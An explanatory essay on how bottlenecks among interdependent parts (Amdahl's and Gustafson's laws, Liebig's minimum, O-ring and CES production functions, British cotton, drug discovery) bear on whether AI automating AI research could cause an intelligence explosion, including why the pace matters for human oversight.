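# Bottlenecks in systems with interdependent parts, and whether they prevent explosive gains from AI

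## What is a bottleneck, and why does it matter for forecasts about AI?

A restaurant kitchen makes meals in three steps. The cooks can chop vegetables for 60 plates an hour, the grill can cook meat for 20, and the waiter can carry out 50. The kitchen therefore serves 20 plates an hour. If the owner buys a machine that doubles the speed of chopping, the kitchen still serves 20, and chopped vegetables pile up beside the grill. A second grill would raise that to 40 plates an hour.

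A bottleneck is the part of a system that currently limits its output, so improving other parts gains little. In the kitchen, the bottleneck is the grill. A bottleneck can move, however. With three grills the kitchen could cook 60 plates an hour, but it would serve only 50 because the waiter would become the bottleneck.

The same reasoning is central to a dispute about the future of artificial intelligence. AI systems now do a good deal of the work of building better AI systems, and they do some parts far faster than people can. Researchers disagree about whether this will make progress faster and faster or the parts that have not sped up will hold back the rest.

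### Complements, substitutes and elasticity

Economists call the kitchen's inputs complements, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the other. A delivery company with ten vans and ten drivers gains almost nothing from an eleventh van until it hires an eleventh driver. Substitutes are inputs that can replace each other. If the company can also deliver parcels by cargo bike, a shortage of vans does much less damage. Most pairs of inputs fall somewhere in between, and the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. Economists call inputs complements when this elasticity is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

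Elasticity on its own is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. If a bakery hires 1 percent more bakers, buys no new ovens and bakes 0.4 percent more bread, the elasticity of bread with respect to bakers is 0.4. In the kitchen, the elasticity of meals with respect to chopping speed is zero. With respect to grill speed it is 1, but only until the waiter becomes the limit, so an elasticity measured today may not hold next year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this point about AI research in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The effect of better AI on further progress could weaken if people, computing power or data become scarce.

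### The steps of AI research

An AI model is a computer program that gets most of its abilities from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts a very large number of values in the model, called parameters, until the model does better at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Training takes a great deal of compute, the computing power that companies use to train models, run them, or test research ideas. An agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.

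Companies improve their models partly by spending more compute and partly by finding better ways to use it. The search for better methods runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose an idea that might improve training.
2. Write the code to test it.
3. Run the experiment, usually on a model much smaller than the company's best.
4. Judge whether the result is real and worth pursuing.
5. Build the idea into a large training run, which produces the next model.

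This is a simplification. There is little data on what AI research consists of day to day, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. The report loosely divides the work between research scientists, who come up with hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas get compute, and research engineers, who write the code, keep experiments running and fix what breaks.

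AI has improved more at some of these steps than at others. In *When AI builds itself*, the AI developer Anthropic describes a test it gives each of its models. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make that code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Anthropic's best model achieved about a threefold speedup, and by April 2026 a newer one achieved about a 52-fold speedup. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But people set the goal and the measure of success in advance, and Anthropic reports that its models remain much weaker than people at choosing goals.

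Experiments also need chips, however quickly someone writes the code for them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. If researchers' thinking and compute are strong complements, a shortage of chips would soon limit how many AI-generated ideas could be tested. If the two are substitutes, better ideas could make up for running fewer experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tested this with data on four AI companies between 2014 and 2024, but its two models gave conflicting answers.

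### What the two sides expect

One side expects AI that improves AI to produce an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid, accelerating growth in AI capability. The idea dates back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s, and some supporters now say when they expect it to happen. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics in which AI has recently made enormous progress, because both offer many well-defined problems with checkable answers. In a later reply to critics, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he predicts that automated research will make as much progress in one year as separated OpenAI's GPT-3 from GPT-6.

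The other side accepts that AI is speeding up research, but thinks that progress will be limited by whatever has not improved. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would still do the essential but hard-to-define work in between, so a human bottleneck would remain. The futurist Ramez Naam puts more weight on diminishing returns, meaning that each improvement takes more effort than the last. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that AI's effect on its own improvement would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam still expects AI to progress very fast compared with almost any other technology.

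Many researchers hold views between these positions. In a November 2026 conversation, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put it above 50 percent. Both thought that even the lower figure called for serious planning. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated AI progress many times under different assumptions drawn from recent trends, holding compute and human labor fixed. Progress still kept speeding up in 49 percent of the runs, a result that mostly reflects how poorly anyone can measure the relevant quantities.

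More evidence may not settle the matter soon. Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants could usually fit awkward facts into the view they already held. At the time, leading models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could see this as a deep limitation, while someone who expected fast progress could reply that the models only lacked good software for the job. Faced with signs of rapid automation, a skeptic could say that AI was finishing the easy tasks first and would reach the next obstacle sooner.

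### Why the pace matters for safety

The answer matters mainly because it determines how much time people have to notice and correct mistakes. In the conversation with Kokotajlo, Erdil described the explosive scenario as something like ten years of progress in six months. Suppose that testers need six months to find a dangerous flaw in a new model and work out how to fix it. In the explosive scenario, the field would meanwhile make progress that would normally take ten years, and the flawed model may have helped to build several generations of successors by the time the testers finish.

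Toner and colleagues also worry that as AI does more of the research, people will see and understand less of it, so a company could miss problems that its own staff would once have caught. Their other concern is that the gap between the models inside a company and those available to the public could widen, leaving outsiders to react to systems they did not know existed.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came to a similar view in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he warns that self-improving AI could outpace people's ability to understand and control it, and calls on companies to slow down. He says even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used that time to study how to make AI systems behave as intended.

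The location of the bottleneck also affects how quickly AI could improve. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, while building a new chip factory takes years. If AI could keep improving through better software alone, each round of improvement could be short. If every round needed new factories, governments would have much longer to respond, and the construction would be hard to hide.

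Narayanan thinks the human bottleneck is worth keeping because it gives people regular points at which to check and redirect the work. But slow progress overall does not make any particular system safe. The economist Charles Jones calls essential tasks that improve slowly and so hold back the whole "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that weak links would delay the economic benefits of AI and might bring some of the risks forward, since an attacker needs to break only one. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith doubts that safety debates should center on an intelligence explosion.

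### Three claims that people often run together

"Bottlenecks will limit AI" can mean at least three things: that gains are less than proportional, that they have a ceiling, or that they cannot accelerate. People often present evidence for one of these claims as if it supported the others.

The easiest claim to support is that overall gains are less than proportional to the improvement in one part. Jones points out that a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, and that nobody is 100 million times more productive. AI companies show a milder version of the same pattern. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Between August and October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research.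 According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace.

Neither number is reliable. Anthropic says that lines of code overstate productivity, and METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Still, an eightfold rise in code alongside a rough doubling in the pace of improvement is what one would expect if writing code is only one of several steps that depend on each other. A doubling is also a large speedup, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year.

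A ceiling is the highest output a system can reach when one part improves without limit and the rest stay fixed. The kitchen's ceiling is 20 plates an hour, however fast the chopping gets. But a system whose gains are always less than proportional doesn't necessarily have a ceiling. If every doubling of AI capability makes a laboratory's research only 41 percent faster, research runs about 32 times as fast after ten doublings and about 1,000 times as fast after twenty.

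Progress at the same laboratory can also accelerate. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months. If each further doubling requires the same amount of research, the next takes 8.5 months, then 6, then about 4, because research keeps getting faster. If each doubling instead requires twice as much research as the last, the intervals grow to 17 months, then 24, then 34. Progress then slows even though nothing caps it. Gains are less than proportional in both cases, with the same 41 percent figure, so predicting whether they will speed up also requires knowing how quickly the problems get harder.

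Progress can also accelerate before it reaches a ceiling. Forethought makes rough, separate estimates of the chance of acceleration and the height of the ceiling. It gives about a 50 percent chance that software improvements alone could sustain accelerating progress, and estimates that software could become around a trillion times more efficient before reaching physical limits. Cunningham and colleagues describe a more modest possibility, a "growth spurt", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of model training that suit it and then stalls on the rest.

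Some of the confusion about explosive AI gains comes from definitions. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that becomes infinite in a finite time. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, also distinguishes this extreme from growth that only accelerates. Any physical limit rules out infinite capability, but it doesn't rule out ten years of progress in six months, the scenario Erdil and Kokotajlo were arguing about.

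## How much can improving one part help the whole?

How much improving one part helps depends on how the parts combine. In a restaurant kitchen where three people chop, grill and carry different plates at the same time, faster chopping doesn't raise output if the grill can cook only 20 plates an hour and is the slowest step. If one person does all three steps for each plate, faster chopping does help. Suppose chopping takes 1 minute, grilling 3 minutes and carrying 1.2 minutes. Each plate then takes 5.2 minutes, so the kitchen serves about 11.5 plates an hour. Doubling the chopping speed cuts the time per plate to 4.7 minutes and raises output to about 12.8 plates an hour, an increase of about 11 percent.

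The times of the steps add up in the lone cook's kitchen, while the slowest step determines the overall speed in the kitchen with three people. Arguments about AI often involve two other cases, one where the qualities of the parts multiply and one where the parts can partly replace each other. Each case has its own formula, and the same improvement can help the whole by very different amounts depending on which formula applies.

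### Amdahl's law

When times add up, Amdahl's law gives the speedup of the whole job:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that improves, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If the whole job used to take 1 unit of time, the unimproved part still takes 1 − p, while the improved part drops from p to p/s.

If a new tool speeds up 80 hours of a 100-hour job by a factor of ten, those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the whole job takes 28 hours, making it about 3.6 times faster. The other 20 hours of work now take up 71 percent of the time, so further improvements to the tool matter much less. Doing the 80 hours of work 100 times faster than before the tool would bring the job down to 20.8 hours. Even if that work took no time at all, 20 hours would remain, so the tool can never make the job more than 5 times faster. In general, if a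 tool speeds up a fraction p of the original working time, it can make the whole job at most 1/(1 − p) times faster.

This ceiling is very sensitive to p when p is large. If the tool handles 95 percent of the work, the ceiling is 20, and at 99 percent it is 100. Predicting a very large speedup therefore requires knowing quite precisely how much work the tool leaves untouched.

The law is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, who made the argument without equations in a 1967 conference paper. Some engineers thought single computers had reached their limit and further progress would come from connecting many of them. Amdahl (1967) replied that about 40 percent of the instructions computers carried out were "housekeeping", meaning managing data, and that this share had barely changed in ten years. Housekeeping seemed to happen in a fixed sequence, so extra processors could not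 share it. Engineers might cut it in half on a machine built for one purpose, but probably not to a third. Amdahl estimated that housekeeping alone would then limit the gain to between five and seven times. The lower figure matches the formula, since half of 40 percent is 20 percent, and 1/0.2 is 5.

### Gustafson's reply

Two decades later, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. Only 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the running time went to work that the processors could not share. For those percentages, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of roughly 110 to 200, but Gustafson (1988) reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*.

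The explanation is that the researchers had made the problems bigger. People who get a faster computer seldom run the same calculation and go home early. An engineer who studies stress in a beam will divide the beam into smaller pieces, or simulate more moments in time, until the program again takes as long as the engineer is willing to wait. The work that processors can share grows with the size of the problem, but loading the program takes about as long as before. Gustafson therefore kept the running time fixed and asked how long a single processor would need for the larger problem:

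scaled speedup = (1 − p) + p × s

In this formula, p is a share of the time on the faster machine. Someone who still works for 100 hours might spend 20 on the untouched part and 80 with the tool that is ten times faster. In those 80 hours they do work that used to take 800, so they do 820 hours' worth of work in 100 hours, a speedup of 8.2. The speedup would keep rising without limit as the tool improved.

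The two formulas are consistent. In a project that would once have taken 820 hours, the 20 hours that don't get faster are only 2.4 percent of the work, and with that share Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 8.2. Amdahl's figure is right for someone who uses faster tools to finish a particular job sooner, while Gustafson's is right for someone who uses them to take on a larger job.

Gustafson's reply works only if the larger job is worth doing and needs little more of the slow part. A patient who is waiting for one test result gains nothing if the laboratory can process ten times as many samples in the same time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies both formulas to people who work with AI agents. It treats the unfamiliar part of a task, which needs human thought, as the work that processors cannot share. Extra agents then let a person handle many more routine problems in the same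 time, but they do little to speed up a single problem that is mostly unfamiliar. The benefit to AI research therefore depends heavily on how far a company can get with a larger amount of routine work, such as testing hundreds of variations on a known method.

### The law of the minimum

The kitchen with three people follows a harsher formula:

output = min(a, b)

Here a and b are the amounts of output that each input could support on its own, and min means the smaller of the two. A bicycle needs two wheels and one frame. With 100 wheels and 30 frames, a factory can build 30 bicycles. Another 100 wheels would not increase that number, but 10 more frames would let it build 10 more.

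Amdahl's law allows larger gains because time saved on one step can be used for the others. When the lone cook saves half a minute on chopping, the cook can use it for the next plate. In the larger kitchen, a specialist who finishes chopping early has to wait for the grill.

Economists call the formula a Leontief production function, after Wassily Leontief, who assumed in his 1941 study of the American economy that each industry uses its inputs in fixed proportions. Farmers and biologists know the same idea as Liebig's law of the minimum. The German chemist Justus von Liebig wrote in 1855 that a soil lacking one nutrient is barren for every crop that needs it, even when all the other nutrients are present.

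*On the Origin of the Theory of Mineral Nutrition of Plants* (van der Ploeg, Böhm and Kirkham, 1999) traces the law to an earlier chemist, Carl Sprengel, who published it in 1828. Sprengel wanted to explain why salt worked as a fertilizer on some fields and failed on others. He reasoned that the fields where it failed either had enough salt already or lacked some other substance the crop needed. A plant that needs 12 substances will not grow if one is missing, and it will grow poorly if one is in short supply.

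Some field data fit this rule well. *The Return of von Liebig's "Law of the Minimum"* (Paris, 1992) compared ways of predicting harvests in two experiments, one that varied nitrogen and phosphorus for corn and one that varied nitrogen and water for cotton. The law of the minimum gave the best predictions in both. But a good fit does not prove that the rule describes what happens inside the plant. *Finding Liebig's Law Of The Minimum* (2021) warns that in some growth models, the law can produce good results with the wrong values for the underlying quantities. Predictions based on those values could then be badly wrong under very different conditions.

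### Chained reliability and the O-ring theory

So far the question has been how much of each part there is, or how fast it works. Parts can also differ in quality, and one bad part can ruin the rest. The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components, and it exploded in 1986 because one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, failed in the cold. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after them. In its simplest form, the formula is

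output = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where B is the output if everyone works perfectly, n is the number of tasks, and each q is the share of the product's value that survives one of the tasks. A q of 0.95 can describe a worker who does the task perfectly 95 percent of the time and otherwise ruins the product. It can also describe a worker who always takes 5 percent off its value.

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, describes an economy where the quality of two tasks, machine maintenance and accounting, falls by half. Output falls by 75 percent, because half of a half is a quarter. The reward for good work in every other task falls by 75 percent too, since careful work is worth less when someone else is likely to spoil it. Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot make up for quality, so a restaurant, for example, cannot replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

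The same multiplication makes small error rates compound quickly over a long chain of steps. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99 percent of the time, the whole chain succeeds only about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Raising each step's success rate to 99.9 percent raises the chain's to about 90 percent.

In the chain where each step is 99 percent reliable, perfecting a single step raises the chance of success only from 36.6 to 37.0 percent. Improving every step can help far more, especially in longer chains. With 1,000 steps, improving each step's reliability from 99 to 99.9 percent raises the chance of success from about 1 in 23,000 to 37 percent. Dependence between parts can therefore magnify a gain as well as limit it. A better AI model could produce such a gain if it carries out every step.

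These figures assume that errors are independent and that nobody fixes them, assumptions that don't always hold. If a reviewer catches nine out of ten mistakes and the worker redoes those steps correctly, the error rate falls from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent per step, and a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 90 percent of the time instead of 37. Errors can also share a cause. If the only possible error is misreading the original instructions, and this happens in 1 percent of attempts, the chain succeeds 99 percent of the time, however long it is.

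Kremer considers a version in which workers notice defects between stages, and uses Rembrandt's workshop as the example. One assistant prepared the canvas and another painted most of a figure. Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the earlier work was good enough. Checking the work this way keeps the workshop from wasting its most valuable labor on a spoiled canvas, though the canvas is still lost. It also explains why the best workers tend to come last, where a mistake would destroy the most.

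Multiplying task qualities together also changes what a firm gains from automation. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation* (2026), study a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and can do them better. If the extra time makes the remaining work 20 percent better, the whole product is 20 percent better, even if the machine does its task only as well as the worker did. A firm therefore cannot judge each task separately, because automating one changes the benefit of automating the next.

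Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to whole economies in *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*. He argues that a problem at any point in a supply chain can cut output substantially.

### Partial substitution and the CES function

Most real inputs are less rigid than wheels and frames. In the earlier bakery example, extra bakers raised output a little even without new ovens. Economists often describe such cases with the constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function:

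Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, and K and L are the amounts of two inputs, traditionally capital (such as machines and buildings) and labor. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on K. The number ρ, which is at most 1, sets how easily one input can replace the other, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are complements if ρ is negative (σ below 1) and substitutes if ρ is positive.

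Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced the function in 1961, in a paper on how far capital and labor can replace each other. According to Biddle's *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020), it immediately influenced economic research, and economists still use it widely. One reason is that it covers several simpler cases. At ρ = 1, output is a weighted average of the two inputs, which are then perfect substitutes. As ρ falls toward minus infinity, the function approaches the law of the minimum.

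To find the ceiling, let the bakery start with K = 1 and L = 1, which gives Y = 1 whatever the values of α and ρ. Now keep K at 1 and add bakers. Since 1 raised to any power is still 1, the formula becomes

Y = [α + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative, L^ρ gets smaller as L grows. With ρ = −1, for example, L^ρ is just 1/L. With an unlimited number of bakers, that term shrinks to nothing, and output approaches

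ceiling = α^(1/ρ)

With ρ = −1 and α = 0.5, output is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/L) and the ceiling is 0.5^(−1), or 2. Twice as many bakers raise output to 1.33, ten times as many to 1.82, and a hundred times as many to 1.98. Amdahl's law gives the same figures for a job in which half of the work becomes L times faster. A second oven would double the ceiling to 4, because the ceiling is proportional to the input that was held fixed.

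Output has no ceiling when σ is 1 or more. If ρ is positive, L^ρ keeps growing as L does, and so does output. At ρ = 0, the formula would require dividing by zero, but output approaches K^α × L^(1−α) as ρ approaches 0. With K = 1 and α = 0.5, that is the square root of L, so every doubling of L raises output by 41 percent, as at the laboratory in the earlier example. The table shows several cases with the same K and α.

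| ρ | σ | Output when L = 2 | Output when L = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.37 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 32 | None |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.46 | 266 | None |

When L doubles, the results are so similar that an economist with ordinary, noisy data could hardly tell them apart, but when L rises a thousandfold, they differ by a factor of more than 100. This is a serious problem for predicting the effects of AI with the function. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that economists often estimate ρ from cases in which the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, whereas automated research could increase labor by many factors of ten. For AI research in particular, the estimates of σ cited in *Efficiency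 vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* range from strict complements to substitutes.

The ceiling also depends on the weight α, which measures how important the fixed input was at the start. With ρ = −0.5, the ceiling is 4 if α is 0.5 but 25 if α is 0.2, so knowing σ exactly is not enough to calculate it.

So far, the bakers have all stayed at their posts. In many workplaces, people can move to the tasks that machines cannot do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes this in a model of research with many tasks, some of which AI can perform and some of which only people can. If a is the share that AI can perform and its work on those tasks becomes unlimited, the model allows research to rise to at most

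(1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the people would produce alone. Suppose that AI can do 80 percent of the tasks. If σ is close to 0, the ceiling is 5, the same as in Amdahl's law, because five times as many people can now work on each remaining task. If σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 25. Plentiful results from the automated tasks then partly make up for scarce results from the rest, which adds another factor of five. If nobody could move, the two ceilings would be only 1 and 5. The way people reorganize their work can therefore matter as much as the elasticity itself.

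### When the method of production changes

All of these ceilings hold only as long as people keep producing in the same way. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed division between the work that speeds up and the work that does not. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) argues that even computers no longer fit this assumption well, because a modern device combines several kinds of processor instead of many copies of one. The law of the minimum assumes fixed proportions, and the CES function assumes that σ stays the same however far the inputs grow.

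Kremer's basic formula has a fixed number of tasks, but he also considers firms that can choose the number. A farmer can scatter seeds and wait, or build terraces, dig irrigation ditches and raise seedlings in a nursery. The second method can produce more, but it offers more chances to make a serious mistake. In Kremer's model, firms with more reliable workers choose products and methods with more steps. Some of the benefit of higher reliability is therefore more ambitious work, which the failure rate alone does not measure. Gustafson's colleagues similarly used their faster machine for larger problems.

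Time also matters because finding a better method usually takes a while. Forethought describes Jones's 2003 hypothesis for why estimates of ρ tend to be higher over longer periods. When a firm suddenly has many more workers, it lacks the equipment to make good use of them. Over the years, people invent production methods that suit the new mix of inputs, and the bottleneck weakens. If this is right, a ceiling estimated from a year or two of data may be far too low for the next twenty years, even if it is accurate for the next one.

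*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) examines how this could happen with AI. In its model, a firm must complete every step in a sequence, as in the law of the minimum. A person can do a step by hand or have AI do it and then check the result. The firm can also let AI run several neighboring steps in a row, with a person checking only the last one. A longer chain needs fewer checks but is more likely to fail somewhere.

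A simplified example shows why better AI might save no time at first and a lot later. Writing a report takes three steps, and each takes a person one hour. AI can do any step almost instantly, but it sometimes fails. A person needs 40 minutes to check its output, whether that covers one step or all three, and if the check finds a mistake, AI starts again. When AI succeeds at each step 30 percent of the time, the quickest method is to do everything by hand, which takes 180 minutes. That is still true at 50 percent, so the improvement saves no time. At 90 percent, a firm that checks after every step needs about 133 minutes on average. A firm that uses the same AI but checks only the finished report needs about 55, even though AI gets all three steps right only 73 percent of the time. The second firm is faster mainly because it skips two of the checks.

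Demirer and colleagues looked for such chains in data on which work tasks people already give to AI. Steps done by AI appeared next to each other far more often than chance would predict. Similar steps were also more likely to be done by AI when AI did the neighboring steps. These results fit the model, but the data don't measure how much more the firms produce. The team had to use a language model to put the tasks in order for one of the two datasets, but it found the same clustering in business processes that practitioners had put in order.

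Reorganizing to remove a bottleneck can create new points of failure. Kremer mentions that McDonald's could not buy beef of the quality it wanted in Russia and was not allowed to import it. The company arranged its own beef production, which got around the problem but left it with more steps that could go wrong.

Amdahl's 1967 paper, now cited as the classic statement of a hard limit, contains a similar reservation. Amdahl wrote that it was difficult to foresee how engineers would overcome the remaining bottlenecks in ordinary computers, since they would already have removed the easy ones, but he added that they had overcome each earlier obstacle.

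## Where does the limit go when one part improves?

Suppose a software team has separate staff to write, review and test each change to its product. The writers can write 10 changes a week, the reviewers can check 14, and the testers can test 30, so the team finishes 10 a week. If a new tool makes the writers ten times faster, they can write 100 changes a week, but the team finishes only 14 because reviewing has become the bottleneck. If reviewing also becomes ten times faster, testing becomes the bottleneck and output rises to 30, so two tenfold improvements have tripled output. A tenfold improvement in testing would then raise output to 100.

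| | Writing | Reviewing | Testing | Changes finished per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 14 | 30 | 10 |
| Writing 10 times faster | 100 | 14 | 30 | 14 |
| Reviewing 10 times faster too | 100 | 140 | 30 | 30 |
| Testing 10 times faster too | 100 | 140 | 300 | 100 |

The order of the improvements affects when the gains appear, but not their total. If the team had sped up testing first and reviewing second, it would still have finished only 10 changes a week. Faster writing would then have raised output from 10 to 100. A manager who judged each project by its immediate results would have called the first two failures and given the third all the credit.

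Most of the writers' new speed is useless while reviewing stays slow, because a tool that made writing only 1.4 times faster would also have raised output to 14 changes a week. If the writers use their full speed anyway, the backlog of unreviewed changes grows by 86 every week.

Moving people to the slow step would help here too. If the team has one person at each step and each can do the others' work just as fast, the team could finish about 26 changes a week with the tool instead of 14.

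### Finding the limiting part

You can find the bottleneck by improving each part slightly, one at a time, and measuring total output. At the start, 1 percent faster writing raises the team's output by 1 percent, while faster reviewing or testing changes nothing. Once the team has the writing tool, only faster reviewing helps. The test can fail when two steps are tied for slowest. If writing and reviewing can each handle 14 changes a week, speeding up only one doesn't raise output, so the team has to improve both.

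Several parts often limit output at once. If one person does all three steps at the original speeds, each change takes a tenth of a week to write, a fourteenth to review and a thirtieth to test, so this person finishes about 4.9 changes a week. Writing 1 percent faster raises output by 0.49 percent, reviewing 1 percent faster by 0.35 percent and testing 1 percent faster by 0.16 percent. These numbers add up to 1, and each equals the share of time that the step takes. With the writing tool, the three numbers become 0.09, 0.62 and 0.29, so reviewing limits output most, though writing and testing still limit it too.

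Biochemists use the same measure to study cells. A cell turns one substance into another through a chain of reactions, and an enzyme speeds up each one. In 1973 Kacser and Burns published what is now called metabolic control analysis, a way to measure how much each enzyme controls the rate of the whole chain. An enzyme's control coefficient is the elasticity of that rate with respect to the enzyme's activity. The coefficients of all the enzymes add up to 1, so biochemists often read them as "shares of control", as *Structural Control of Metabolic Flux* explains.

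The coefficients add up to 1 because doubling every enzyme in a cell would double the speed of every reaction, according to *Linear analysis near a steady-state of biochemical networks*. One percent more of every enzyme therefore gives 1 percent more output, and each enzyme's coefficient is its share of that 1 percent.

One enzyme can control the rate of a whole chain, or several can share control. When one enzyme becomes more active, it uses up its raw material and its product builds up. These changes slow that enzyme down and usually speed up the next one, so the chain's rate depends on both. Control can also shift between enzymes as conditions change. *The promiscuous enzyme medium-chain 3-keto-acyl-CoA thiolase triggers a vicious cycle* describes a computer model of how cells break down fat. When the starting material was scarce, the enzyme that brings it into the chain had a control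 coefficient of 1 and the others had coefficients near 0. When the material became so plentiful that the chain slowed down, a different enzyme had the most control.

Control shares are reliable only for small changes. Making writing ten times faster raises the output of the person who works alone by only 78 percent, because writing's share shrinks as it gets faster. If the share stayed at 0.49, output would triple.

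### British cotton

Making cotton cloth takes two main steps, spinning yarn and weaving it. In 1733 John Kay patented the flying shuttle, which let weavers work faster, and spinners struggled to keep up. James Hargreaves invented the spinning jenny in the mid-1760s, Richard Arkwright followed with the water-frame later that decade, and Samuel Crompton invented the mule around 1779. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, so weaving became the bottleneck. Edmund Cartwright began work on a power loom in 1784.

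The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg used the term "compulsive sequences" for chains of events in which an improvement in one part creates an imbalance that people have to correct before they can get the improvement's full benefit. He uses the cotton industry as an example in *The Direction of Technological Change* (1969).

Early spinning jennies raised output per spinner more than output per worker, because the cotton also had to be cleaned and straightened before spinning. *After the great inventions* (Maw, Solar and colleagues, 2022) estimates that a spinner with an early jenny made about three times as much yarn as one with a hand wheel. But one preparer could supply three hand spinners, while a jenny might need a preparer of its own. Yearly output per worker, counting both spinners and preparers, only doubled, from about 94 pounds of yarn to 187.

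Over the following decades, manufacturers introduced powered machines to prepare cotton and built larger, faster spinning machines that needed fewer workers. By 1850 each worker produced about 2,919 pounds a year, roughly 31 times as much as by hand. Most of that gain came from improvements made after the famous inventions.

The weaving bottleneck took longer to overcome. Cartwright spent about £30,000 on the power loom and never made a profit from it. Manufacturers instead hired more hand weavers, who reached nearly 250,000 in number around 1810 to 1820. In their best years, these weavers earned two or three times as much as a laborer. Allen (2016) argues in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* that their high pay made even a poor machine worth using. William Horrocks's loom of 1803 averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. It could compete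 partly because factories ran it for longer hours and employed women at lower wages.

Horrocks's loom also depended on a dressing machine that Thomas Johnson patented the same year, 1803. Hand weavers spent a lot of time coating their threads with flour paste. Johnson's machine coated the threads before they reached the loom, so one weaver with an assistant could run two looms. Allen calculates that without it, Horrocks's loom would not have covered even its running costs. By 1860 power looms averaged 200 passes a minute. Bessen found in *More/Better Machines* that an American weaver in 1902 made over 25 times as much comparable cloth per hour as one in 1802.

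Part of the traditional story is disputed. Allen attributes the spinning machines to the high wages that spinners earned after a long expansion of the wool industry, and gives the flying shuttle no role. There is better evidence that cheap yarn led to the power loom. Allen calculates that if weavers had earned only a laborer's wage, a loom would have had to make about 64 passes a minute to be worth installing, and says manufacturers did not reach that speed until 1822. In Ulster, where labor was cheap, people still wove linen by hand in the 1840s, although power looms needed only small changes to weave it. Power weaving spread there in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had pushed wages up.

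### Drug discovery

In drug discovery, researchers made some steps much faster or cheaper, yet got fewer new drugs for their money. Scannell and Bosley (2016) list some of these improvements in *When Quality Beats Quantity*. New methods in the 1980s and 1990s let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules per year. DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. The cost of testing large collections of molecules against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. But between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold. Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend "Eroom's law" in 2012, spelling Moore backwards after Moore's law, which describes the rapid improvement of computer chips.

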